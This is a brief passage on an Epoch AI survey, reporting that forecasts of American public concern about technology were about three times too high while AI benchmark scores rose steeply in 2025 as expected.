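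In Epoch AI's survey, the forecast of public concern was too high by a factor of three. Scores on all five benchmarks rose steeply during 2025, as the forecasters expected, but the share of Americans who named technology as the country's main problem rose only from about 0.4% to 0.6%.
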